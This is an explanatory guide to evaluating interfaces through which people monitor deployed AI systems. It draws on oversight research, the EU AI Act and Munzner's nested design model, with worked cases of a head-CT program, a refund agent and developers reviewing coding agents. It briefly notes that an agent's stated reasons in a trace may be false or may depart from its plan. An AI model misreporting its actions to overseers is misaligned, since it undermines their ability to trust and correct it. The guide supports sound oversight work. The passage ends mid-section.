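# How to evaluate interfaces that let human overseers monitor deployed AI systems

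## What does an oversight interface do, and what counts as evidence that it works?

Organisations that deploy AI systems often assign overseers, people whose job includes monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. For example, a radiologist checks the findings of a program that reads scans, a hiring manager reviews the scores a program gives to job applicants, and an engineer follows a software agent as it edits code. An overseer may be an expert in the work itself or, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out, someone with special training in spotting AI failures. Overseers rarely see the system directly. They rely on screens, alerts and controls, which together make up the oversight interface, so they will probably miss a fault that the interface doesn't show.

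Much depends on human overseers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through long tasks, cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. Such an agent takes many steps and leaves a trace, which is a record of those steps, its calls to software tools and its stated reasons. Few overseers could read every trace from a busy system, so an organisation may add an automated monitor, which is software (often another AI model) that scores or flags activity before a person sees it.

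### Monitoring and intervening

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as the deliberate activity of monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. They define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

An overseer needs both a view of the system's behaviour and the authority to stop it. Without that authority, they can't act on the faults they see, and without the view, they can only guess when to intervene. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, lists four things that an overseer needs: epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), causal power (being able to change what happens), self-control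 and fitting intentions. A good interface can do a lot to provide the first two but very little about the overseer's intentions.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses the word "oversight" differently. It reserves "control" for operational measures before or during the system's operation, and uses "oversight" for review after the fact and for policy and governance. By these definitions, a radiologist who overrides a result before it reaches the patient is exercising control. The distinction is useful because the two jobs have different deadlines. But the EU's AI Act uses "human oversight" for much of what the paper calls control, and overseers need an interface for both.

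Gaube and colleagues' worked example is a program that looks for acute bleeding in the brain on head CT scans. It marks suspicious regions and gives a probability, and a radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan with that help and decides what to do. Oversight is a separate task, which is to catch the program's diagnostic errors and fix the problems it causes in the workflow. A senior radiologist audits decisions, a clinical safety officer watches for drift (a change over time in the system's inputs, outputs or performance), and other software records diagnoses and flags possible mistakes. A radiologist who reads a scan with the program's help is a user, but she also acts as an overseer when she rejects its finding and reports the pattern to the safety team.

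Testers need to distinguish between reading scans and monitoring the program. A display that speeds up scan reading could still be poor for noticing that the program has begun to miss bleeds on images from a new scanner.

### What different overseers need to see

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three kinds. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs while someone can still halt or correct them. In systemic oversight, people review many cases and change the AI system, the workflow or staff training. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For the head-CT program, the three kinds look roughly as follows.

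| Kind | Overseers | What they need to see | What they can do | How their tools can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | The program's flag, outlined region and confidence score, beside the image and the patient's history | Override or ignore the output, seek a second opinion, escalate | Misleading highlights, badly calibrated confidence, too many false alarms |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Trends in alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, logs and case replays | Recalibrate or retrain, redesign alerts, restrict or suspend use | Incomplete logs, averages that hide clinically serious errors |
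| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit trails, adverse-event reports, evidence of use outside the approved purpose | Require retraining, restrict deployment, withdraw certification | Late reports, missing data, records that nobody can follow from one system to another |

Their general definition describes compliance officers as monitoring in real time, but in the head-CT example the officers work from periodic audits and incident notifications. The example seems more believable than the definition.

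Some faults appear only across many outputs. In another of the framework's examples, a program scores recorded job interviews, and poor audio combined with a non-native accent leads to transcription errors and lower scores. A hiring manager looking at one low score may suspect a bad transcript if the interface shows the transcription error rate, but she can't see that non-native speakers as a group are scoring lower. A technician can see this on a dashboard of scores by group, but that dashboard wouldn't help the manager decide whether to invite this particular applicant.

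Alerts and traces serve more than one kind of overseer. The person on shift uses an alert to decide which case to open next, and the safety team uses a month of alerts to see a trend. An investigator uses a trace to reconstruct an incident, but a trace may also be the main view that anyone has of an agent in the middle of a task. The reasons stated in a trace are only the agent's own account. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that a persuasive transcript is weaker evidence than a verified final state across repeated trials. If an agent states in its trace that it cancelled a booking, the overseer also needs the booking record.

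Even a well-designed interface may not be enough to oversee some systems. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

### Four things that can fail separately

When a company reports that its oversight works, it may mean that the AI system, the automated monitor or the interface is good, or that the overseers perform well. Any one of these can easily be good while another is poor. For example, a hospital might use an AI program to read scans and an automated monitor to check each result for signs of error. During a night shift, a scan arrives from a patient with a small bleed.

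- The AI system fails: the program gives the scan a low probability of bleeding. The monitor marks the result as doubtful, the worklist moves the scan to the top, and the radiologist finds the bleed.
- The automated monitor fails: the program marks the bleed correctly, but the monitor labels the result a probable false alarm. The screen shows that label next to the image. The radiologist studies the image and dismisses the label.
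- The interface fails: program and monitor are both right, but the worklist sorts scans by time of arrival and shows the score only after somebody opens the scan. The patient waits behind a dozen routine cases while the radiologist works down the list exactly as the hospital's instructions require.
- The overseer fails: program and monitor are right, the scan sits at the top of the list with the region outlined, and the radiologist takes the bleed for a harmless calcification and overrides the result.

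The patient does well despite the faulty program or the faulty monitor, and badly with the faulty worklist or the mistaken radiologist. So a good outcome does not show that every part is sound, and a bad one does not show which part to repair. To learn about the interface in particular, a tester has to hold the rest steady: the same scans, the same program and monitor, comparable radiologists, two different worklists. (An interface can also go wrong in several ways of its own, which Tamara Munzner's nested model of visualization design sorts into four layers.)

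The AI system's accuracy is an especially poor stand-in for the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review on 39.2% of tasks and the other on 29.6%. That is a difference of 96 reviews per thousand tasks, which nobody could have predicted from the accuracy figures.

### Evidence that proves less than it seems to

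Evaluators can learn much less from the presence of a stop button than from its absence, which would be a serious finding. Controls are still the easiest evidence of oversight to point to: the agent asks before it acts, the screen has approve and stop buttons, and a named person is responsible for pressing them. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Approval prompts can come too often, use language too technical for the person reading them, or arrive after the decision that mattered. People get used to them and may rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes with enough confidence. Manheim and Homewood similarly complain that when a person's job is to approve computed decisions, they supply a "veneer" of oversight over an essentially automatic process.

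A high approval rate is compatible with nearly any level of care. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 actions and 20 of them are faulty. An overseer who rejects only those 20 approves 98%, but so does one who rejects 20 at random and stops an average of 0.4 faulty actions. An overseer who approves everything without looking reaches 100%. The approval rate means little unless someone independently determines which actions were faulty.

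User satisfaction and reported confidence are weak evidence on their own, because overseers often learn of a fault they missed only weeks later, or never, so the miss cannot lower the rating they give right after using the interface. An interface that suppresses most alerts might well be more pleasant to use. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, and someone under that illusion would presumably report feeling confident. Designers should still listen if overseers complain that they cannot read the alerts, and confidence becomes informative once a tester compares it, case by case, with whether the overseer was right.

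### Outcomes that would show it

Better evidence comes from what overseers do in cases where someone else knows the right answer. Testers can measure the share of faults that overseers detect, but they also need to count the sound cases that overseers flag by mistake, since an overseer who flags everything detects every fault. Real faults may be rare, so testers can add known faults, called seeded failures, to the cases.

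Detection is only half of the definition, so testers also have to check whether the intervention was correct. A radiologist may notice a problem and then choose the wrong remedy, or override a correct result. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding standards. The first, handover, requires the human to take over safely when the AI system fails or reaches its limits. The second, error detection, requires the human to recognise inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The third, synergy, requires people to rely on the system when it works and step in when it does not, to the point where the pair does better than either alone. An interface that falls well short of synergy could still be worth having if it helps prevent more harm than overseers add by overriding good results.

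The same record should include time and workload. A correct override doesn't help the patient if it arrives after the surgeon has begun, and an overseer who catches every fault at ten cases an hour may miss most of them at sixty. Avoided harm is the most important outcome but the hardest to measure, because serious harm may be rare and nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient without the overseer. Evaluators will often have to use detection and correct intervention as proxies, which is reasonable as long as the test cases resemble the faults that cause harm.

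The evaluation group at the Dagstuhl seminar proposed a broader set of measures:

- for the organisation, documentation, costs and overall indicators of success;
- for overseers, their motivation, efficiency, mental load and knowledge of the domain, the AI model and the oversight task;
- for the AI system, its performance with and without oversight;
- for the supporting technology, how well people can interpret it, how well it helps detection and how well it predicts;
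- for interventions, time to resolution, coverage of delegation and agreement with protocols.

The list is a helpful reminder of what to record, but it mixes ends with means. Motivated overseers with excellent documentation can still miss faults. The comparison with and without oversight matters most because it comes closest to measuring what the overseers add.

When the results are poor, examining the means helps to diagnose why. For each missed fault, evaluators can use Gaube and colleagues' preconditions for monitoring and intervention to check whether the relevant information was available in time, whether the overseer noticed it and interpreted it correctly, whether she had the authority and skill to act, and whether any available action would have helped. Interface designers can help with most of these problems, but they can't give an overseer authority that her employer has withheld.

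### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*, version of 27 July 2026) requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation and detect anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the override and stop provisions as demands for causal power and self-control. Article 14 sets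 no minimum detection rate and prescribes no test.

It does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety legislation in Annex I, which include medical devices. A head-CT program would normally fall under the later date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal note from November, notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are published. High-risk systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it does not.

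It is much less clear how an auditor should check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period and be tested on whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Experiments are expensive, need people who know how to run them, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear when to repeat them, for instance after an update to the AI system or a change of staff. For some risks, such as unfairness, there may be no agreed right answer for scoring overseers' decisions.

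One option Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results are unclear. But a bad interface can clearly pass a checklist. The hospital whose worklist left a bleeding patient waiting would pass every item if it had a trained radiologist, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button. It would be safer to require an experiment whenever the possible harm is severe, whatever the checklist shows.

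## How does the layered design model work, and which test belongs to which layer?

A hospital that blames its worklist for a missed bleed still has to find out what is wrong with the worklist. The designers may have misunderstood what radiologists do on a night shift, shown them the wrong data, displayed the right data badly, or written software that runs too slowly. Tamara Munzner's nested model, published in *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (2009), separates these possibilities and gives each its own tests. The paper won a Ten Year Test of Time Award at InfoVis in 2019, and designers still use the model, recently for *ParetoLens* (2025), a tool for exploring the sets of solutions that evolutionary algorithms produce.

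### The four layers

The domain layer covers who the users are and what problems they have, in their own vocabulary. Designers study a group of users and make a detailed list of the questions they ask and the actions they take. This requires watching them work, because users who simply reflect on their own needs tend to leave a lot out. The list also has to be specific. Munzner considers "cure disease" too vague a problem to design for, and prefers something like investigating measurements of gene activity alongside the network of interactions between the genes. For an overseer, "keep the agent safe" would be similarly vague.

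At the abstraction layer, designers translate those questions into generic tasks and data types. Typical tasks are finding an extreme value, sorting, filtering, comparing and looking for anomalies. Typical data types are a table, a network, or a field of values across space. Designers often have to derive new data at this point. For example, they could turn a table of payments into a network by linking any two accounts that exchanged more than a certain amount.

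At the encoding layer, designers use the tasks and data types to decide how to draw the data and how the user can act on them, for instance with a line chart, a button that sorts and a slider for the time period. At the algorithm layer, they write code that carries out that design automatically and efficiently.

Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so an early error affects everything after it. If designers choose the wrong abstraction, the system won't solve the users' problem even if the drawing and code are perfect. Munzner's example is a group of early tools for people who got lost while browsing the web. The designers drew the network of links between pages because they assumed searchers needed to see it. But people can find a page without picturing that network, so the drawings only gave them more to think about. She cites one of her own papers, from 1995, for this mistake.

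Designers rarely work through the layers strictly in order. Trouble with a drawing, for example, may well send them back to the users. Separating the layers is still useful because it lets designers check each decision on its own, whenever they made it.

### Data and task in one layer

The abstraction layer contains two decisions: what data to show and what task the user will do with them. *Visualization Analysis & Design*, a later set of lecture slides by Munzner, treats these as separate questions (what does the display show, and why is the user looking at it?) but keeps them in one layer. Counting them separately gives five concerns instead of four. *The Four-Level Nested Model Revisited*, a 2012 workshop paper by Meyer, Sedlmair and Munzner, raises the possibility of splitting the layer in two.

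Checking both matters more than the count. A list of every head scan with the program's score contains the data needed to spot drift, but a safety officer would have to calculate the rates over time herself.

These five concerns differ from the five layers in *A Nested Model for AI Design and Validation* (Dubey, Yang and Hattab, 2024), which are regulation, domain, data, model and prediction. Dubey and colleagues drew on Munzner, but their model is for building AI systems that comply with regulations, and it has no layer for display design.

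### Threats and tests

A threat to validity is a specific way in which a design choice at one layer can be wrong. Munzner pairs each threat with tests. Designers can carry out immediate validation before they build the layers below, while downstream validation has to wait for a working version of those layers. (The algorithm layer has nothing below it, so there "downstream" just means after someone has written the code.)

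| Layer | Threat | Immediate validation | Downstream validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Wrong problem: the users don't have it | Interview and observe the target users | See how many of them adopt the tool |
| Abstraction | Wrong abstraction: the chosen tasks and data don't solve the problem | None listed | Let target users try the tool on their own work and collect examples of its usefulness; study its use in the field after deployment |
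| Encoding | Ineffective encoding: the drawing or the controls don't get the data across | Justify the design by known principles of perception and cognition; expert review | Laboratory experiment measuring time and errors; analysis of the images the system produces |
| Algorithm | Slow or incorrect algorithm | Analyse computational complexity | Measure running time and memory; check that the images match the intended design |

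Munzner considers none of the immediate tests sufficient alone. The table's most worrying gap is in the abstraction row, because she also describes this layer as often the hardest to get right. The essential test for this layer is to have target users do their own work with the system, which requires both an encoding and an algorithm. She suspects this is why field studies of deployed systems are so rare.

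Prototypes let designers get early reactions to the abstraction and the encoding without any algorithm. Designers can show users a paper mock-up or run a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software.

Munzner considers adoption a weak signal because many good tools fail to gain users and some bad ones succeed. It is still useful because it reflects what people choose to do. An overseer whose employer requires a particular interface has no such choice, so adoption is probably an even weaker signal for oversight interfaces than for other tools.

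### Why a bad result can point to the wrong layer

A downstream test of an outer layer also tests every layer inside it. People may therefore do badly with a sound abstraction because its encoding is poor, or with a sound interaction design because the code is slow. Suppose a safety officer can drag a slider to compare this week's alerts with last week's, but the chart takes eight seconds to redraw, so she gives up after a few tries. A tester who only counts how often officers use the slider might conclude that they don't need to compare weeks.

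Testers can tell the two explanations apart by computing all the charts in advance, so that the slider responds immediately, and then repeating the test. A good result is easier to interpret, because every layer involved must have worked well enough for that test.

Munzner includes informal usability studies in her diagram of methods but does not count them as validation. Designers use them to find things to improve, and the participant can be anyone except the designer. If a volunteer finds the stop button within two seconds, the designers still haven't learned whether overseers would know when to press it. Munzner still thinks designers should run these studies before any laboratory or field study, because nobody can draw useful conclusions from a trial of a system that people can't operate.

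Designers also generally use expert reviews to improve a system, but Munzner accepts them as immediate validation for an encoding. She adds that it would be dangerous to rely on them alone.

### Tests that don't match the claim

According to Munzner, weak visualization papers often make a claim about one layer and test another. For example, a researcher might propose a new kind of chart and then report how quickly the code draws it. This tests the algorithm but doesn't show whether people can read the chart.

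A similar mistake is to treat a laboratory experiment as evidence that users need to do the task it tests. Munzner cites an experiment by Robertson and colleagues in which people analysed trends faster with static displays than with animation. The result is good evidence about encodings, but it can't show that any particular group of users needs to analyse trends, because the experimenters chose the task.

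A vendor selling an oversight interface could easily make the same mistake. If the vendor reports that participants found 95% of the traces marked in red, the result shows that the red marks are visible, but not whether the marked traces are the ones overseers need to find.

### LiveRAC, a monitoring tool for web hosting

*LiveRAC* (McLachlan, Munzner and colleagues, 2008) describes a tool for staff who keep a large company's web-hosting servers running. Their situation resembles AI oversight in one important way. The existing monitoring system raised about 10,000 alarms a day, of which one or two called for action, and staff used blanket rules to delete many of them.

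LiveRAC displays a grid with a row for each device and a column for each group of measurements, such as processor load. Each cell contains a chart that shows more detail as the cell grows, from a plain coloured block to a full line chart. Users can sort the rows by any column and enlarge the cells they care about, which shrinks the rest. Munzner's 2009 paper goes through the project layer by layer.

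For the domain layer, the researchers interviewed the target users, senior operations staff called life cycle engineers. This should have been an immediate test, but it came late because the researchers needed management's approval to meet the engineers. They built prototypes first and used them to win over a designer of the company's tools and then the company's directors. The seven life cycle engineers among the 14 participants joined only in the last of four phases.

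Because of the delay, the researchers put significant work into processing alarms before they learned that the engineers cared less about alarms over long periods. They also learned late that the engineers had to export data for their reports and would have lost interest in a tool that couldn't do it.

At the abstraction layer, the data type is a collection of time series, and the tasks include searching, sorting and filtering. Munzner notes that the researchers reasoned in the opposite direction from her model. They argued that web hosting was a good domain for studying time series, but under her model, they would have argued that time series were the right data for web hosting.

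They tested the abstraction in an informal three-month field study. Managers encouraged people to try LiveRAC but didn't require it. Thirteen people used it in 38 logged sessions, and four of the engineers accounted for 24 of those. One engineer noticed that the load on some of 11 web servers that should have behaved alike had dropped almost to zero for weeks. The servers were still running and reporting measurements, so a simple check for dead machines would have missed the problem.

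Finds like this are fair evidence that the engineers could see useful data. But the researchers didn't count the faults the engineers missed and had no comparison group, so the study can't provide a detection rate.

For the encoding layer, the researchers justified their choices with established principles, for example, that people compare charts more easily side by side than from memory. They also discussed images of the results. They deliberately kept the default colours of the engineers' existing tools, although other colours would have been easier to tell apart.

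An earlier laboratory study found that the stretching and shrinking slowed people down, but the engineers in the field study had less trouble with it than the researchers expected. The researchers suspect that shortcuts for enlarging a cell or column helped. The field study didn't compare the engineers' speed with another method, so its findings don't contradict the laboratory result.

Munzner lists no test at the algorithm layer and says her own paper doesn't discuss algorithms, though it does report that the display stayed responsive with 4,000 devices and 20 channels of data.

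### A screen for overseeing a refund agent

A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a day. The agent reads the customer's message, checks the order and the returns policy, and then pays or refuses. An overseer watches on a screen and can reverse decisions or pause the agent.

After someone rewords the policy, the agent begins wrongly refusing refunds for goods that arrived damaged. It handles about 400 of these requests a day and used to refuse 5% of them, or 20, all correctly. It now refuses 30%, or 120, so it wrongly denies refunds to 100 customers a day. Whether the overseer notices depends on all four layers.

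At the domain layer, the designers might wrongly assume that overseers are there to stop fraud, when a separate team deals with fraud and the overseers' job is to help customers whom the agent has wrongly refused. A screen for catching fraud would concentrate on the refunds that the agent paid, so it might not show the damaged-goods refusals. The designers could test for this error by sitting with overseers for several shifts and noting which cases they open and what they look up.

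Suppose the designers understand the job but make an error at the abstraction layer by listing all refusals in a table sorted by amount. The table helps the overseer find the largest amount, but the overseer needs to compare refusal rates across request types and over time. Refusals for broken mugs would sit far down the list. A single overall refusal rate wouldn't help much either. If the agent normally refuses 1,200 of the 10,000 requests, the extra 100 refusals raise the rate only from 12% to 13%.

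The designers need to derive a separate rate for each reason that customers give. To test the abstraction, they could let overseers use a working version on their own shifts for several weeks, and record which problems the overseers find and how they respond. A paper mock-up filled with last month's decisions would give an earlier hint.

Even with the right rates available, the designers could make an error at the encoding layer. They might draw a grid of coloured cells, one for each reason and hour, on a scale from white at 0% to dark red at 100%. 5% and 30% are both fairly pale on that scale, so an overseer could easily overlook the change. A laboratory experiment would test this. Half the overseers would use the grid and half would use small line charts to find the reason whose rate has changed, and the testers would measure time and errors.

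Finally, the algorithm might be too slow even if the design is sound. Suppose the program rereads the shop's entire history at each update, which takes six hours. If requests arrive evenly through the day, the agent wrongly refuses about 25 more customers before the jump appears on the screen. Testers can replay a recorded day and time the delay between the agent's decisions and the updated chart. They should also compare the rates on the screen with rates they calculate separately, to check that the program's results are correct.

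All four errors have much the same symptom: the overseer misses the change or catches it late. A manager who knows only that might send the overseer for more training. It makes sense to search for the error from the inside out, because replaying a day takes perhaps an afternoon, while a field trial takes weeks and would be hard to interpret if the rates on the screen were wrong.

### A layered framework for explainable AI

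*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2018) recommends the same direction of testing for AI systems that explain their decisions. Its framework has three layers. The outermost contains the system's goals and what it should explain, the middle contains the interface that presents the explanations, and the innermost contains the algorithm that generates them.

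Each layer includes both design and evaluation. Designers start with the goals and work inward, but evaluators start with the algorithm and work outward, because an unreliable explanation would distort the results of every later test.

| Layer | Design question | What evaluators measure |
|---|---|---|
| System goals | What is the explanation for, and what should it cover? | Reliance, trust, performance of person and system together |
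| Interface | In what form should users see it? | Users' understanding, satisfaction and mental model of the system |
| Algorithm | How will the system generate it? | Trustworthiness of the AI model, and how faithfully the explanation represents the model |

Mohseni and colleagues tried the framework on an assistant that helps ordinary readers spot fake news. After reviewing the explanations, the team removed mislabelled articles from the data, which improved the AI model. When they tested the interface, they found that the explanations were cluttered with keywords that mattered little to the model's decision. They then ran large studies with crowdworkers and analysed how the crowdworkers thought the assistant worked. From this they discovered that the model was usually more confident when it classified a story as fake than when it classified one as true, because the data contained unequal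 amounts of fake and true news. This test at the outermost layer exposed a fault in the innermost one, even though the algorithm had already been through several rounds of testing.

Mohseni and colleagues' model differs from Munzner's mainly in the innermost layer. Munzner's covers only the algorithm that draws the display, whereas theirs also includes the AI model and the method that explains it. This addition is useful for overseers who rely on an agent's stated reasons. If those reasons are false, an overseer could still read them quickly and accurately, so the display would pass every test of its encoding.

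The outcome measures are more mixed. In the fake-news case, users' trust in the assistant and how often they agreed with it could both rise without anyone catching more errors. Another measure, whether the stories that users shared were true, is closer to what matters. Mohseni and colleagues admit that the framework gives little detail at each step and needs more case studies.

### Blocks and guidelines

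*The Nested Blocks and Guidelines Model* (Meyer, Sedlmair and colleagues, including Munzner) keeps Munzner's four layers and adds structure inside them. A block is the outcome of a design decision at one layer. For example, a network is a block at the abstraction layer, a diagram of dots and lines is a block at the encoding layer, and a particular method for positioning the dots is a block at the algorithm layer.

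A guideline describes how blocks relate. Some guidelines compare blocks within a layer, for instance that one algorithm runs faster than another. Others match blocks in neighbouring layers, for instance that different hues suit categorical data. A finished system is a stack of blocks, or more often several, because most users have several tasks.

This vocabulary helps with diagnosis at the abstraction layer. Meyer and colleagues point out that designers identify tasks but design data. Tasks already exist in the users' work, though designers may misunderstand them. Designers choose what form the data take, even when they keep the original one.

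In one of their examples, the designers of a genome assembly tool first drew a network with strands of sequence as dots and the overlaps between them as lines. They swapped the two after noticing that the biologists often reasoned about the network the other way round. In the refund case, designers who never realised that overseers compare rates have misunderstood the task. If they did realise it but calculated a single rate for all requests, they have chosen their data poorly. More observation might fix the misunderstanding, but fixing the single rate requires a different calculation.

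Meyer and colleagues also show why a guideline from one study may not hold in another. Micallef and colleagues tested seven ways of presenting probability problems, including plain text and several kinds of diagram, on members of the general public. They couldn't reproduce the benefits that earlier studies had reported, and rejected the earlier guidelines for this group. Their study used familiar blocks at the encoding layer with different people at the domain layer. An oversight team that adopts a chart because it worked well for students probably faces the same risk.

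Domains that are hard to compare directly may still share abstractions. A hospital's safety officer and a shop's refund overseer do very different work, but both may need to notice that a rate has changed in one group out of many. If so, evidence about how to display such a change in the hospital is at least a reasonable starting point for the shop.

Visualization research can't yet supply such matches reliably. Meyer and colleagues find that the field has many blocks for encodings and algorithms but far fewer for tasks, especially mid-sized tasks, which are larger than finding a minimum value but smaller than confirming a hypothesis. Much of an overseer's work seems to fall in that range.

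### Limits that Munzner concedes

Munzner acknowledges that her model oversimplifies. She deliberately passes over many subtleties of evaluation to give very clear guidance, and her lists of threats and tests are not exhaustive. The layering also works best when the domain is fairly stable, which may not be true of AI systems.

She also thinks one of its assumptions is unlikely to be completely true: that people make sense of complex data through a series of small tasks that testers can study separately. One LiveRAC engineer sorted the devices by processor load, noticed an unusual spike in the top one, and then widened the time period to see whether it was a recurring trend that might affect capacity planning. Separate laboratory tests could easily measure how well people do each of these steps, but they wouldn't show whether an engineer would think to go from one to the next. Overseers who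 investigate a suspicious trace work in much the same way, so testers should give them at least some whole investigations to carry out.

The boundaries between layers are also debatable. Munzner considers merging the domain and abstraction layers, since a description of a domain may be of little use until someone abstracts from it. She separates them because they need different field studies, one before the design and one after deployment.

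She calls the line between encoding and algorithm murky, and her example is again a paper she co-wrote, about a system for drawing large networks. It looks like an algorithms paper, but it relies heavily on a discussion of how good the pictures look, which amounts to an unstated claim about encoding. Meulemans (2026), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Information Visualization*, proposes an additional layer between the two.

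The exact boundary between layers usually doesn't matter to someone testing an oversight interface. If labels overlap so badly that an overseer can't read them, knowing whether the encoding or the algorithm caused the problem doesn't help her. The boundary matters more when separate teams handle the design and the code, because each may assume that the other has checked the labels.

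## Does the interface fit the work that overseers do?

At the domain layer, the threat is that designers build for a problem that overseers don't have. They may misjudge who will use the interface, or greatly overestimate how much time and authority that person has.

Designers can check for this before they design anything, by watching overseers at work and interviewing them. They can check again after deployment, by tracking whether overseers take up the interface and how they use it over months. Munzner assigns field studies of deployed tools to the abstraction layer, because they mainly test whether the chosen tasks and data help. But a study that lasts for months can also show that the designers misunderstood the job.

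### Why asking people isn't enough

Munzner calls it "notoriously insufficient" to ask users to reflect on their own actions and needs. The workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* illustrate this. The researchers recruited 12 people who had graded students' work in psychology or computer science, and met them in groups of three for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, each group had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

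Most participants began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. All four groups later agreed that this was inefficient. One psychologist knew that the job was to oversee the AI, but said that the layout of the answers brought back old grading habits. In interviews beforehand, participants would probably have described the job they intended to do rather than the grading they actually did.

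After discussion, the participants decided to check only some of the tests, but disagreed about which ones. Some wanted to check extreme cases, such as zero or full marks, because they expected the AI to make more errors there. Others wanted to check students who might fail because of an error. Others preferred tests that were easy or fun to check. To help find the AI's errors, an interface would need to show unusual answers, but to help prevent unfair fails, it would need to list students near the pass mark. Checking the fun tests might make the job more bearable, but there is no particular reason to expect errors in them.

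In the second session, the groups designed their own interfaces on paper. Two deliberately left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests, and one separated finding errors from fixing them, so that overseers wouldn't go back to grading. These ideas are plausible, but nobody used the paper designs to oversee anything. The researchers' twelve design considerations, which draw on the workshops and a theory of job design, are therefore best treated as hypotheses. The participants had also never used AI to help with grading, so they could report only first impressions.

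Overseers may also be poor judges of how well they are doing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. An overseer who is missing defects may therefore sincerely tell an interviewer that they have all the information they need.

Interviews are more useful when they cover specific cases. "What did you do with the last refund you reversed?" is a better question than "What would help you?" It's better still to sit beside the overseer and record which cases she opens and which she skips. Observers should pay particular attention to what she does away from the screen. If she keeps a private spreadsheet or regularly consults a colleague, the interface may well be missing something.

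### How developers oversee coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who used AI agents at work, 12 of them daily. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's run, without offering a definition of oversight.

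The researchers found four kinds of oversight work. Developers set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They drafted plans with the agent and broke large tasks into small ones. They occasionally watched the agent run, and they reviewed what it produced.

The overseers did very little watching. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Catching a mistake partway through didn't always help. One developer found that the agent didn't recover after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

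The interviews describe what these developers do, not what they ought to do, so they aren't enough to conclude that developers have no use for a live view of the trace. The researchers suspect that developers skipped monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, a live view could become important once the tasks get longer. Or developers might watch more if the traces were easier to read, or if they could correct an agent without starting over. The designer needs to find out which explanation is right before dropping the live view.

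Review was the kind of oversight that developers discussed most, and they had found ways to shorten it:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

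Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations. That seems fair, since a full review could easily take more time than the agent saves. But each shortcut lets through a predictable kind of fault. For example, someone who reads the plan and skips the code will miss an agent that departed from its plan. Testers can therefore use the list of shortcuts to decide which faults to plant.

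Developers also oversaw the agent more closely when the stakes were higher, so the same tool has to support both close review and light oversight. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

Several developers felt they had little control over how the agent operated. One had to ask another team to install the agent and believed that team had picked the model. Extra settings in the interface can give such a person more control, but only if the organisation lets them use those settings.

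The sample limits how far these findings extend. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and nearly all were experienced programmers at well-funded companies. The researchers also relied on what developers told them and didn't watch them work, so the accounts have the weakness that Munzner warns about, and developers may skim more than they admit or realise.

### What counts as a failure depends on the job

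*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

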